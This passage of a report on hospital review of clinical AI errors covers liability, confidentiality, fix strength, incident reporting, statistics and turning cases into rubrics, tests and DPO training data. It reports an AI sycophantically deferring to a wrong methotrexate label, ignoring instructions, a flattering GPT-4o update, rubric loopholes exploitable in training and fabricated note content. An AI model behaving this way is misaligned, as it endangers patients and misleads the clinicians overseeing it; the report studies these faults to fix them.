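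How much this protects doctors depends on what "as intended" means. Bettelheim and Owens describe an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor with such a licence could argue that the intended use of its product includes a doctor's independent check, so a doctor who relied on a wrong answer didn't use it as intended. Unless the law limits such terms, doctors could lose the protection in the cases where they need it.

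The framework could also change what doctors and vendors disclose. Doctors with legal protection should be more willing to report an AI's errors, but they would also have a reason to blame the AI for their own. Vendors facing lawsuits would have more reason to withhold their logs.

### When blaming the AI lets people off

The AMA represents physicians, and its proposals would, unsurprisingly, protect them. Blaming the AI can be as convenient as blaming the doctor, and a panel that looks only for the AI's faults will miss cases like those in the Kenyan trial, where officers often mishandled sound advice.

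Firms can benefit too, because a vendor can blame the doctor who signed, the doctor can blame the hospital that installed the tool, and the hospital can blame the vendor. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* describes how this can leave nobody liable. "The model hallucinated" is a particularly comfortable conclusion because it seems to explain the error without identifying anything for anyone to do.

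A panel can avoid this by asking about each party separately. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* distinguishes legal liability from the clinician's duties, the hospital's governance and the vendor's obligations, though people often confuse them. In the methotrexate case, a doctor should know that arthritis patients take the drug weekly, the hospital should have had an automatic check on dosing frequency, and the vendor's model shouldn't have deferred to the label on the bottle. The panel can accept all three findings, assign each party a fix, and leave legal liability to the courts.

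### What the law keeps confidential

Doctors may speak less freely if a patient's lawyer can later read the minutes. American law offers two main protections, and neither covers everything.

State laws on peer review generally keep a review committee's deliberations and conclusions out of malpractice cases. Sandborg and colleagues note that state law protects the work of Stanford's committees. The details vary by state, and federal courts hearing claims under federal law have often refused to recognise the privilege. The privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a lawyer can still obtain the patient's chart and question the doctor about what happened.

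The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects "patient safety work product". This includes analyses that a hospital prepares for and reports to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects such reports and helps hospitals learn from them. It also includes deliberations within the hospital's system for preparing those reports. Courts generally can't order a hospital to hand this material over, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. States can still limit the protection in practice. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's supreme court held that the federal Act didn't override it.

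The Act doesn't protect original records, and sending a copy to a patient safety organisation doesn't change that. An AI's audit log, which the system creates in ordinary use, would most likely count as an original record. The results of re-running the AI 100 times for a review would have a much better claim to protection, as would the panel's opinion of why the doctor accepted the answer.

Sharing a case with the vendor is harder, though often only the vendor can fix the model. The federal protection also requires confidentiality, so a hospital can face a fine for disclosing protected material outside the permitted exceptions. One exception lets it share material about a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a company that must report to the agency on the product's safety. But as Bettelheim and Owens point out, the FDA doesn't oversee all the AI in health care.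 This exception may not cover a general chatbot or drafting tool.

A hospital can also share protected material with a contractor that does patient safety work on its behalf, as long as the contractor doesn't pass it on. A vendor that investigates one hospital's case might qualify, but it is less clear that the vendor could then use the material to improve its product for every customer.

Material that a hospital shares with a vendor under these federal exceptions generally remains privileged. State privilege is less dependable, because in some states a hospital may lose it by voluntarily showing the material to outsiders. Neither protection is likely to cover the vendor's own engineering records, which a patient's lawyer could request directly. The vendor may also become the hospital's opponent in court, where a panel's frank criticism of a doctor would help the vendor's case.

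The safest course is probably to write two documents. The panel keeps its analysis within the protected system. The vendor gets a short technical report, drawn from the original records, that gives the AI's version, its answer, what a safe answer would have included, and the request with patient details removed. That report has no special protection, but it contains little that a court couldn't obtain anyway, and an engineer needs it to reproduce the fault. A hospital should have its lawyers settle this arrangement in the vendor contract before the first serious case.

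None of these laws addresses the Philadelphia radiologists' fear that their own department would use the records to judge them. A privilege that keeps records from a patient's lawyer doesn't stop the radiologists' supervisors from using them.

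## Getting fixes made and checking that they hold

Once a panel has agreed on what went wrong, it has to choose a fix, and some fixes work much better than others. An email telling doctors to take care with methotrexate takes almost no effort to send but helps only while they remember it, whereas prescribing software that blocks a daily dose works even if they forget.

### Ranking fixes by strength

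In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs drew up an "action hierarchy" along these lines, adapting a ranking that other industries had used for decades to protect their workers. *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide from the non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement, gives a version with three tiers. The weakest tier includes training, new policies, warnings and double checks, because they rely on people to remember and take care. The middle tier includes checklists, extra staff and software alerts. The strongest includes simpler processes, standard equipment and forcing functions, which make an error impossible, such as a drip line with a connector that fits only the right tube.

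IHI wants every review to produce at least one action from the top two tiers. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* call for one such action per root cause. Both allow weaker actions as temporary measures.

Hospital investigations seldom recommend measures from the top tier. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 investigations of very serious incidents in Australia. They rated 6% of the recommended measures as strong, 51% as intermediate and 43% as weak. Only a fifth of the investigations recommended a strong measure, and 14% recommended nothing. The investigators almost always reported taking a systems approach, yet nearly half of the causes they identified concerned the people involved.

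In *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023) collected 4,579 recommendations from hospitals in six countries and territories. Training was the most common type, at 27%, and only 16 were forcing functions. Another 656 were too vague to classify, including 280 from one Brazilian hospital that amounted to "provide counseling".

A better method of investigation doesn't necessarily lead to stronger fixes. England's health service has replaced root cause analysis with an approach that looks at the whole system. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it at one mental health trust. The newer investigations involved families more and analysed systems better, but most of the proposals in both sets belonged to the weakest class, including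 a newer one that "Professionals should demonstrate in‐depth professional curiosity".

It is less certain that strong actions prevent more harm. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found strong evidence that engineering controls such as physical safeguards work better than other approaches. But preventing a factory accident is different from improving a doctor's decision, and Lea and colleagues found little evidence for the hierarchy in health care. None of their 11 studies fully reported whether the same incidents happened again. In one, local managers thought 84% of the completed actions had improved matters, but they were judging their own hospitals' work.

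Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) question the ranking itself in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*. Clinical teams at four British hospitals had planned 42 safety measures. Under a similar hierarchy, 35 of them counted as weak, including measures as different as training sessions and longer hours for ward pharmacists. Liberati and colleagues argue that a measure's fit to the hazard matters more than its type. If staff don't know how to do a procedure, for example, training may help more than new equipment.

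Penda's experience supports them to some extent. Coaching, which would rank as weak in the hierarchy, was part of the package that roughly halved unresolved red alerts in Kenya. The hierarchy is probably most useful for prompting questions. A panel that has written only "retrain staff" should ask whether anything could make the error impossible, and then whether that stronger action would deal with the fault it found.

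### What counts as a strong fix for an AI

Warning users is a weak fix for AI problems, as it is for others. A banner telling doctors to check every draft works only if they stay alert through hundreds of good drafts, which people do badly. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the American hospital group MedStar, described a simulation in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

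Changing the workflow can be stronger. IHI rates having two nurses calculate a dose independently as an intermediate action, but having one nurse check the other's calculation as a weak one. By the same reasoning, having a pharmacist look for mistakes in the AI's draft is a weak action. It becomes an intermediate one if the pharmacist works out the refill from the original records and then compares it with the draft. This takes longer, so a hospital has time to do it only for the riskiest drugs.

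A fixed rule outside the model is the closest equivalent to a medical connector that fits only the right tube. Ordinary code checks the proposed order and blocks it if methotrexate is scheduled more than once a week, regardless of how the doctor worded the request or which version of the AI is running. The rule needs an exception for cancer patients who take methotrexate on consecutive days. It also needs to block the order rather than display an alert, because IHI classes computer alerts as intermediate in strength and doctors who see too many tend to click through them.

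Restricting use removes the AI from the task altogether, as Utah did when it barred Doctronic's system from renewing controlled substances. A restriction enforced by the software is stronger than one that exists only in a memo. Doctors also lose the AI's good answers, and some may turn to a personal chatbot that keeps no log for the hospital.

Returning to an older version works well when an update caused the problem. OpenAI did this when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. Going back doesn't fix a fault that both versions share, so reviewers should run the failed case on the older version before anyone switches. It also brings back any faults the update had corrected, and the hospital needs the vendor to keep the old version running.

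Changes to the model itself, such as new instructions or further training, are harder to rank because a model may not follow an instruction, as happened in the methotrexate case.

Mui and colleagues don't rank the five fixes they propose for that case, but IHI's examples suggest where each belongs.

| Proposed fix | Likely strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check on how often the patient takes methotrexate | Strong if it blocks the order, intermediate if it shows an alert | Covers one drug |
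| Step to verify the medication history | Intermediate as a required checklist, weak as a written policy | Staff may tick the box without phoning the old clinic |
| Pharmacist review of high-risk refills | Intermediate if independent of the draft, otherwise weak | Takes up pharmacists' time |
| Warning when outside records are incomplete | Weak | Doctors may ignore it |
| Monitoring of similar refills | Prevents nothing directly | Finds errors only after they happen |

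A hospital that can put only one of these in place should choose the automatic check, because a daily dose can kill. But if the AI is re-run and also defers to wrong labels for other drugs, the verification step would protect against more of the danger, even though it ranks lower. Monitoring is worth having with either, because it can show whether the fix worked.

### An owner, a date and a test

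IHI recommends making one person responsible for each action, with the authority and resources to carry it out, rather than a committee whose members can each assume that another is handling it. Each action needs a completion date and at least one measure of success, with an expected level and a date for checking it. IHI also recommends that the chief executive or another senior manager approve or reject each action and explain any rejection, so that the team can propose something else.

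These requirements are modest, but most of the planned improvements at the French hospitals had no deadline, and François and colleagues found that about a quarter of the conferences kept no record of the actions they agreed on.

A process measure shows whether staff made the change, and an outcome measure shows whether it helped. The chief pharmacist might own the methotrexate check and have 30 days to get it running. The process measure could be how many of 50 dummy orders for daily methotrexate the software blocks, which should be all of them. The outcome measure could be the number of unsafe methotrexate orders that reach the pharmacy over the next year. The pharmacist should also count legitimate cancer prescriptions that the check blocks by mistake, because doctors who are annoyed enough by the check will eventually get it removed.

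Some protective steps are needed before the full review is finished. IHI asks staff to make the situation safe immediately, rate the risk within 72 hours, and finish the review within 30 to 45 days. With an AI, the first step may mean switching off one function. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes deciding beforehand what would trigger a suspension, such as one serious error attributable to the system or an error rate above a set threshold. Nobody has shown that such triggers reduce harm, but they mean staff don't have to argue about whether to stop a popular tool while patients are at risk.

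*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), adds that a hospital needs a substitute workflow for any tool it might suspend. It also recommends that each tool, even one supplied by a vendor, have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology. When either owner leaves or changes jobs, the hospital has to name a successor, because a fix can lapse if nobody is looking after it.

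The *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025) from ASHRM, an American association of hospital risk managers, suggests holding a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the review's last meeting, then checking that staff have kept to the change for 12 to 18 months. For an AI, the owner should also repeat the dummy orders after every update to the model or the prescribing software, because either update could break the connection between the two.

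The panel that decides whether a fix worked should be independent of the vendor. IHI keeps people who were involved in an event off the review team, though the team still interviews them, because they may steer the review away from their own part or, out of guilt, demand excessive remedies. A vendor's engineers are in a similar position and also have a commercial interest. They should explain the system and supply evidence, but not vote on whether the fix worked.

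A hospital that builds its own AI has the same conflict of interest. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend a governance team that shares as few members as possible with the team running the tool. Bowditch and colleagues favour permanent, independent investigators like those in England and Norway. A small clinic can't afford either, but it could swap reviewers with a neighbouring clinic.

### Where a report goes

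Staff at Duke Health, Duke University's hospital system, use the ordinary safety reporting system and flag events that involved an AI. A clinician who understands AI, a monitor from the governance team, and the tool's clinical and technical owners then join the usual review. The clinician records the severity, cause and remedy, and the owners carry out the remedy. Serious cases go to senior leaders. Complaints that aren't safety events, such as awkward screens, go on a separate list, and a dashboard shows whether problems are becoming more common.

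The scheme depends on users knowing an AI was involved. MedStar has a similar option in its reporting system, which Ratwani called "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of 124 hospital quality and safety leaders. Of these, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% knew of an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision. Another 35% were unsure.

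When the fault lies in the model, the report has to go to the vendor, whose response depends largely on the contract. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to agree on a procedure for safety concerns and require notice of any version change that might affect patients. Ratwani pointed out that sellers of electronic records typically have "hold-harmless" clauses, which leave the hospital with the liability, and saw something similar happening with AI. Such a clause gives the vendor less reason to fix a fault quickly. A large hospital could also insist on a reply within a fixed number of days and a promise to alert other customers, but a small practice will probably have to accept the standard terms.

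A hospital can also report to ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates medical technology. Its Problem Reporting Network dates from 1972, and in August 2026 ECRI explicitly opened it to errors and near misses involving AI. Reporting is free and confidential. According to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, its experts investigate each report and, if they believe there is a specific hazard, notify the manufacturer and encourage a correction. They also tell the sender what they learned and may publish an alert. ECRI can't compel a vendor to act, but an alert could warn hospitals that haven't heard of the original case.

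Patient safety organisations can pool their members' confidential reports and send back patterns that no single hospital could have seen. ECRI helps run one, and its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* drew partly on members' data. These organisations can't order a vendor to fix a model, and confidentiality limits how much detail they can pass on.

American regulators have legal powers over AI only when it counts as a medical device. Hospitals must notify the FDA and the manufacturer of any death that a device may have caused, and the manufacturer of any serious injury it may have caused, within ten working days. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The FDA's MAUDE database contains these reports and voluntary ones from clinicians, according to the agency's *Medical Device Reporting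 (MDR)*.

MAUDE is useful for discovering that a problem exists, but not for finding out how common it is, because many events go unreported and the database doesn't record how often people used each device without trouble. A report also doesn't establish that the device caused the harm. A larger gap for AI is that many documentation and administrative tools fall outside the FDA's authority, as Joyce and colleagues note. If a general chatbot gave the methotrexate answer and a pharmacist caught it, the hospital would probably have no federal duty to tell anyone.

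European device law covers more near misses. Manufacturers must report incidents that might have led to serious harm, as well as those that did. They have 15 days in most cases, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health. Great Britain introduced similar duties and deadlines in June 2025. British clinicians can also report device problems through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

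The EU's AI Act separately requires vendors of high-risk systems to report incidents that cause serious harm. Hospitals using such systems will have to inform the vendor immediately. In practice, both duties depend on the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed. If the AI is also a medical device, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. A drafting tool that is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system falls outside both sets of rules.

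### Whether the problem has really gone away

Suppose pharmacists at the clinic network catch 12 unsafe AI refills in the quarter before a fix and five in the quarter after it, with the same number of refills in both. That fall of 58% could plausibly be chance. If the fix did nothing, each of the 17 unsafe refills was equally likely to fall in either quarter, like a coin toss. The chance of five or fewer in the second quarter would be about 7%, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction (the two-sided p-value) would be about 0.14, or one in seven.

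The fix may still have worked. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 90% to a rise of about 27%, so the panel can't tell yet. Longer observation would help. The table assumes that the events continue at the same two rates.

| Period before and after the fix | Events before | Events after | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter each | 12 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Two quarters each | 24 | 10 | 0.02 |
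| Four quarters each | 48 | 20 | 0.001 |

If the network already has records from before the fix, it can check whether the quarter with 12 events was unusually bad without collecting more data. If it was, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. After the fix, the pharmacists should keep looking for errors in the same way. Voluntary reports often dwindle as interest fades, so a fall in reports may mean only that people have stopped sending them.

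However, a long period of observation gives the vendor more time to update the model, and any improvement may be due to the update rather than the fix. Recording the model version with every event helps the panel notice an update, but it can't separate the two effects if the fix and the update came in the same month.

Introducing the fix at different sites at different times can help show whether it caused the fall in events. Suppose the network had given the fix to half of its clinics, chosen at random, and the 12 earlier events had been split evenly between the halves. If two of the five later events happened at clinics with the fix and three at clinics without it, most of the fall would have happened anyway. If all five happened at clinics without it, the fix would look much more effective, though five events are still too few to be sure. The other clinics would get the fix in the next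 quarter, which would provide another comparison. A network with more clinics could introduce the fix at a few of them each month, in random order.

This design has drawbacks. Doctors who work at two clinics may carry new habits from one to the other, and patients at the last clinics wait longest for protection. The network shouldn't make anyone wait for a block on daily methotrexate, which staff can test with dummy orders in an afternoon. Staggering makes more sense for a fix with uncertain benefits, such as a new warning or an extra pharmacist's review, where the network might otherwise spend years paying for something that doesn't help.

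## Turning findings into tests and training data

A block on daily methotrexate protects patients only at the hospital that installs it, while a correction to the model could help every hospital that uses it. But a vendor's engineers can do little with a finding such as "the AI mishandled a refill". They need test requests, a way to score the answers and, for some training methods, examples of better answers. A review panel is well placed to write these because it has already worked out what a safe answer was.

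### Writing a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that experts write for scoring an answer. The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a test for language models that OpenAI published in 2025. Each criterion has a short text, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the answer met it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

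The table applies an invented rubric of this kind to three answers in the methotrexate case. The original answer is the one the AI gave. The brief answer tells the doctor to confirm the schedule with the old clinic before refilling, and to repeat the blood tests. The detailed answer includes everything an expert could want, but then renews the daily dose for a week so that the patient doesn't run out.

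| Criterion | Points | Original | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies daily dosing as a dangerous error | +10 | No | No | Yes |
| Advises confirming the schedule with the old clinic | +8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asks how she has been taking it and warns of toxicity | +6 | No | No | Yes |
| Arranges follow-up blood tests | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a daily dose | −10 | Yes | No | Yes |
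| **Score out of 26** | | −8 (−31%) | 10 (38%) | 16 (62%) |

Under this rubric, the original answer correctly ranks last, but the detailed answer scores higher than the brief one, even though, of the two, only the detailed one could kill the patient. The simplest fix is to fail any answer that recommends a daily dose, whatever else it contains. A model trained on this rubric would learn to write the detailed answer, so a panel should test any new rubric on a few deliberately bad answers before anyone relies on it.

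Criteria also work better when a grader can check them without much medical knowledge. In another of Mui and colleagues' constructed cases, the AI recommended amoxicillin "at standard dosing" for a 17-kg child with an ear infection but gave no dose. "Gives a total of 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day, in two doses" is a better criterion here than "Gives an appropriate dose" because it applies the recommended 80 to 90 mg per kilogram to this child.

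### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail.

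A language model, GPT-4.1, does the marking. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with physicians about as much as they agreed with one another. Doctors often disagree, so this doesn't mean the marking is accurate, but a panel of doctors might not do much better.

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, paperwork and medical research. About a third of its examples come from doctors who looked for weaknesses in the models, and it includes the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise appear. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and internet access.

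OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent scores, which OpenAI revised in September after finding a misconfiguration in its tests of Astra. HealthBench Hard contains the harder conversations, and HealthBench Consensus contains criteria that at least two physicians validated.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
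| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 |

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, meaning that the remaining differences in scores are weak evidence of which model is better. It recommends the Professional version instead. Comparing scores from different years is also risky. OpenAI reported 67.2 for GPT-5 on the original test, before it began adjusting scores for length. Astra, a newer model, has an unadjusted score of 56.9, but the lower score doesn't necessarily mean it is worse, because answer lengths and grading methods may have changed.

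A hospital can't tell from average scores whether a particular fault has been fixed. Before the clinicians' product launched, doctors tested it on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. A case review would start with the remaining answers, about 28 of them.

### From one case to a set of tests

The panel needs several versions of each test request, because a model can learn the answer to one version alone. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers reworded prompts without changing the medical facts or the right answer. When several models disagreed substantially about an answer, medically trained annotators checked and ranked the candidate answers. This saves experts' time, but models can also agree on a wrong answer.

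For the methotrexate fault, suppose the panel picks five medicines that patients don't take daily: methotrexate tablets, semaglutide injections, fentanyl patches, weekly alendronate for weak bones and weekly high-dose vitamin D. It prepares 80 requests, 16 for each medicine. Eight of the 16 have a wrong or missing schedule, and in the other eight the records are complete and the refill is fine.

The vendor's engineers may train on the 48 requests about methotrexate, semaglutide and alendronate. The panel holds back the 32 about fentanyl and vitamin D, plus the original request. If the model improves on the 48 but not on the 32, it has learnt about those three drugs without learning to check schedules. Splitting the 80 requests at random would hide this, because nearly every test request would closely resemble one in the training set.

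The requests that the panel keeps back become regression tests, which every new version of a system must pass so that old failures don't return. Because a language model's answers vary, each test needs many runs. By the rule of three, a panel needs about 60 runs without an error to be confident that the model recommends the dangerous dose less than 5% of the time.

A collection of tests can become too strict. If a hospital has 200 stored cases and runs each one 20 times per round, a model that gives one bad answer in 1,000 will give at least one bad answer in about 98% of rounds. A rule that blocks any version with a single bad answer would block almost every version. The panel has to decide which errors are serious enough to block a version. It should block one that recommends a daily dose of methotrexate, but probably not one that forgets a reminder about folic acid.

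OpenAI runs tests of this kind on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It checks whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Both checks are useful because a model can fix one mistake and make another. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

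A collection made only from failures will also make the next model look better than it is. Suppose an AI answers 100 of 1,000 requests incorrectly, purely by chance, and the hospital stores those 100. A new version that is no better will also fail about one time in ten, so it will get about ten of them wrong and appear to have removed 90% of the errors. The hospital can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old version on the stored cases on the same day as the new one, because the old version would also get about ten wrong.

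### Choosing how to change the AI

There are roughly four ways to change what a model does, and they need different data.

| Change | Data needed | Who can make it if the model is closed |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or reference material | The text, plus test cases | The hospital, if the product lets it edit them |
| Fine-tuning on corrected answers | Requests, each with a good answer | The vendor, or the hospital through the vendor's fine-tuning service, if there is one |
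| Training on pairs | Requests, each with a better and a worse answer | The same |
| Reinforcement learning | Requests, a rubric and a reliable grader | Usually only the vendor |

If the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are openly available, a hospital with the right engineers can do all four.

New instructions are the obvious place to start because someone can write or remove them within an hour. For methotrexate, an instruction could require the AI to state how often the patient should take a drug, and the source of that information, before recommending any refill. The AI in this case did not follow a more general instruction to name missing information, so nobody should assume it will follow this one until it passes the tests. Reference material, such as a drug guide, helps most when the AI lacks a fact.

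Re-running a case can help the panel choose a fix. In the invented experiment, the error seemed to come from following the bottle's label and not from a lack of drug knowledge, so a drug guide would add little and it would be better to train the AI to question a label.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Engineers show the model each request with its corrected answer and adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. The examples don't identify which part of the model's old answer was dangerous.

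Training on pairs supplies that contrast. A case review produces pairs almost as a by-product, since the reviewers have the AI's bad answer and have written a better one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to minimise this loss:

L = −E [ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

- x is the request, y_w the better answer and y_l the worse one.
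- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each ratio therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become.
- β is a positive number, often about 0.1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which here is the predicted chance that an expert would prefer the better answer.
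- E means the average over all the pairs, and the minus sign makes a good prediction a low loss.

Before training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49 if training makes the safe methotrexate answer ten times as likely and the dangerous one a tenth as likely. The loss also falls to 0.49 if the safe answer becomes half as likely and the dangerous one 1/200 as likely, because it depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. The model would then be giving some other answer, which nobody has reviewed. Engineers should therefore re-run the case and read what the model now writes, whatever happens to the loss.

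In *MedLLM* (2026), DPO sharply widened the gap in probability between right and wrong answers in a very small medical model, but barely changed its accuracy. *MedLLM* interprets this as evidence that, at this size, DPO sharpens distinctions the model can already make and doesn't add knowledge. Larger models may behave differently, but the result is another reason to check whether the AI has learned that methotrexate is a weekly drug before training it.

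Engineers can also get the worse answers by running the model repeatedly. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026), researchers had a model write small programs for medical calculations at eleven temperature settings. The incorrect programs, which often differed from the correct one by a single coefficient or variable, became the worse answer in each pair. Better answers can be harder to find. In *Gaokerena* (2026), a paper on a Persian medical model, about 19 in 20 pairs relied on a stronger model's reasoning, and the rest came from the weaker model correcting itself.

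Reinforcement learning can train a model without an example answer. The model writes several answers to each request, a grader scores them with the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This method suits cases with many acceptable answers. But the grader marks thousands of answers that no doctor will read, so a loophole in the rubric can do more damage in training than in an ordinary test.

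### What developers have done with clinicians' feedback

AI companies have used clinicians to correct their models on a large scale since at least 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported on a ChatGPT update that more than 170 mental health experts had helped shape. The update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standard for conversations with people in distress. In September 2026, OpenAI published an open test for such conversations, which it had developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

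For general medicine, OpenAI has a network of more than 260 physicians. By January 2026 they had reviewed over 600,000 of its models' answers, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their feedback had "directly informed model training". OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the physicians assess example answers and identify what each one missed, which provides material for rubrics. In a comparison based on 3,500 reviewed responses, a separate panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by doctors.

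OpenAI also found that, in real traffic, the share of health answers its automated monitors flagged for possible factual problems fell by 71% in two months. The improvement is probably real, but GPT-5.5 Instant came out during that period and a new model differs from the old one in many ways, so it's unclear how much the physicians contributed. A company could measure their contribution by training one version with their feedback and one without.

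These physicians mostly review examples that OpenAI gives them, rather than failures that hospitals send in. OpenAI doesn't train on content that customers share with ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals. That is good for privacy, but it means a doctor can correct the same mistake every week without the correction reaching the model, unless someone deliberately sends the case to OpenAI.

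### Learning from doctors' edits

The easiest feedback to collect would be the changes doctors already make to AI drafts. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined how doctors edited notes from an AI scribe in 30,000 American patient visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the AI couldn't have made from the information it had. The doctor might have seen a rash, for example, or spoken to a colleague after the recording stopped.

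The panel's corrected answer should contain only what the AI could have known. In the methotrexate case, a doctor might phone the old clinic and change the draft to "Old clinic confirms weekly dosing; refill 10 mg once a week". This is an excellent clinical note, but a model trained on it may start to report phone calls that nobody made. The corrected answer should instead advise calling the clinic.

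Jeong and colleagues tested a remedy on simulated edits because real ones aren't publicly available. They had three small open models draft summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, then had GPT-5.5 edit the drafts to match what the patients' doctors had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable. The researchers then split the edits to each summary into separate changes and undid those that the patient's earlier notes didn't support or that reflected only one doctor's style.

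Models trained on the unfiltered summaries came closer to the doctors' versions on several measures but added more unsupported content. Models trained on the filtered summaries kept much of the improvement and largely avoided this problem. The edits were simulated, so a hospital should expect real ones to be messier. The main finding would probably still hold, since it follows from what information the model is given.

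### Describing a failure well enough to automate the repair

A panel may not need to know how to retrain a model if it can define the failure precisely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. One was sycophancy, defined as "caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding the truth". The methotrexate answer, in which the AI went along with a patient's mistaken request, looks similar.

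For each failure, people had chosen three to five tests that measured it in different ways. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score, and then tried again. They knew the names of the tests but never saw the questions. They also couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods trained the small model on its own answers.

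On all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model's score on a test they didn't know about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for fixing seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. The comparison favours the agents, because they could make about 150 attempts and keep the best. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score.

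In another experiment, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. This suggests that the most valuable human contribution was defining the failure and choosing the tests. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

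An early attempt on a much stronger model was also encouraging. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to correct all ten failures at once, using about 2,400 examples, or about 240 per failure. The trained model scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. A panel's 48 training requests might therefore be too few, but an AI could reword them into several hundred.

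None of the ten failures in the study was a clinical error, and nobody tried to teach a model about drugs, so medical faults caused by missing knowledge may need different methods. The approach also relies on tests that can reliably measure success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks where people can't easily judge the results, automated research can produce convincing work with critical errors that nobody notices. A finding such as "recommends a daily dose of methotrexate" is easy to test for, but a panel that reports "shows poor clinical judgement" may get back a model that only appears to have improved, because that finding is hard to test for.

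### Side effects of retraining

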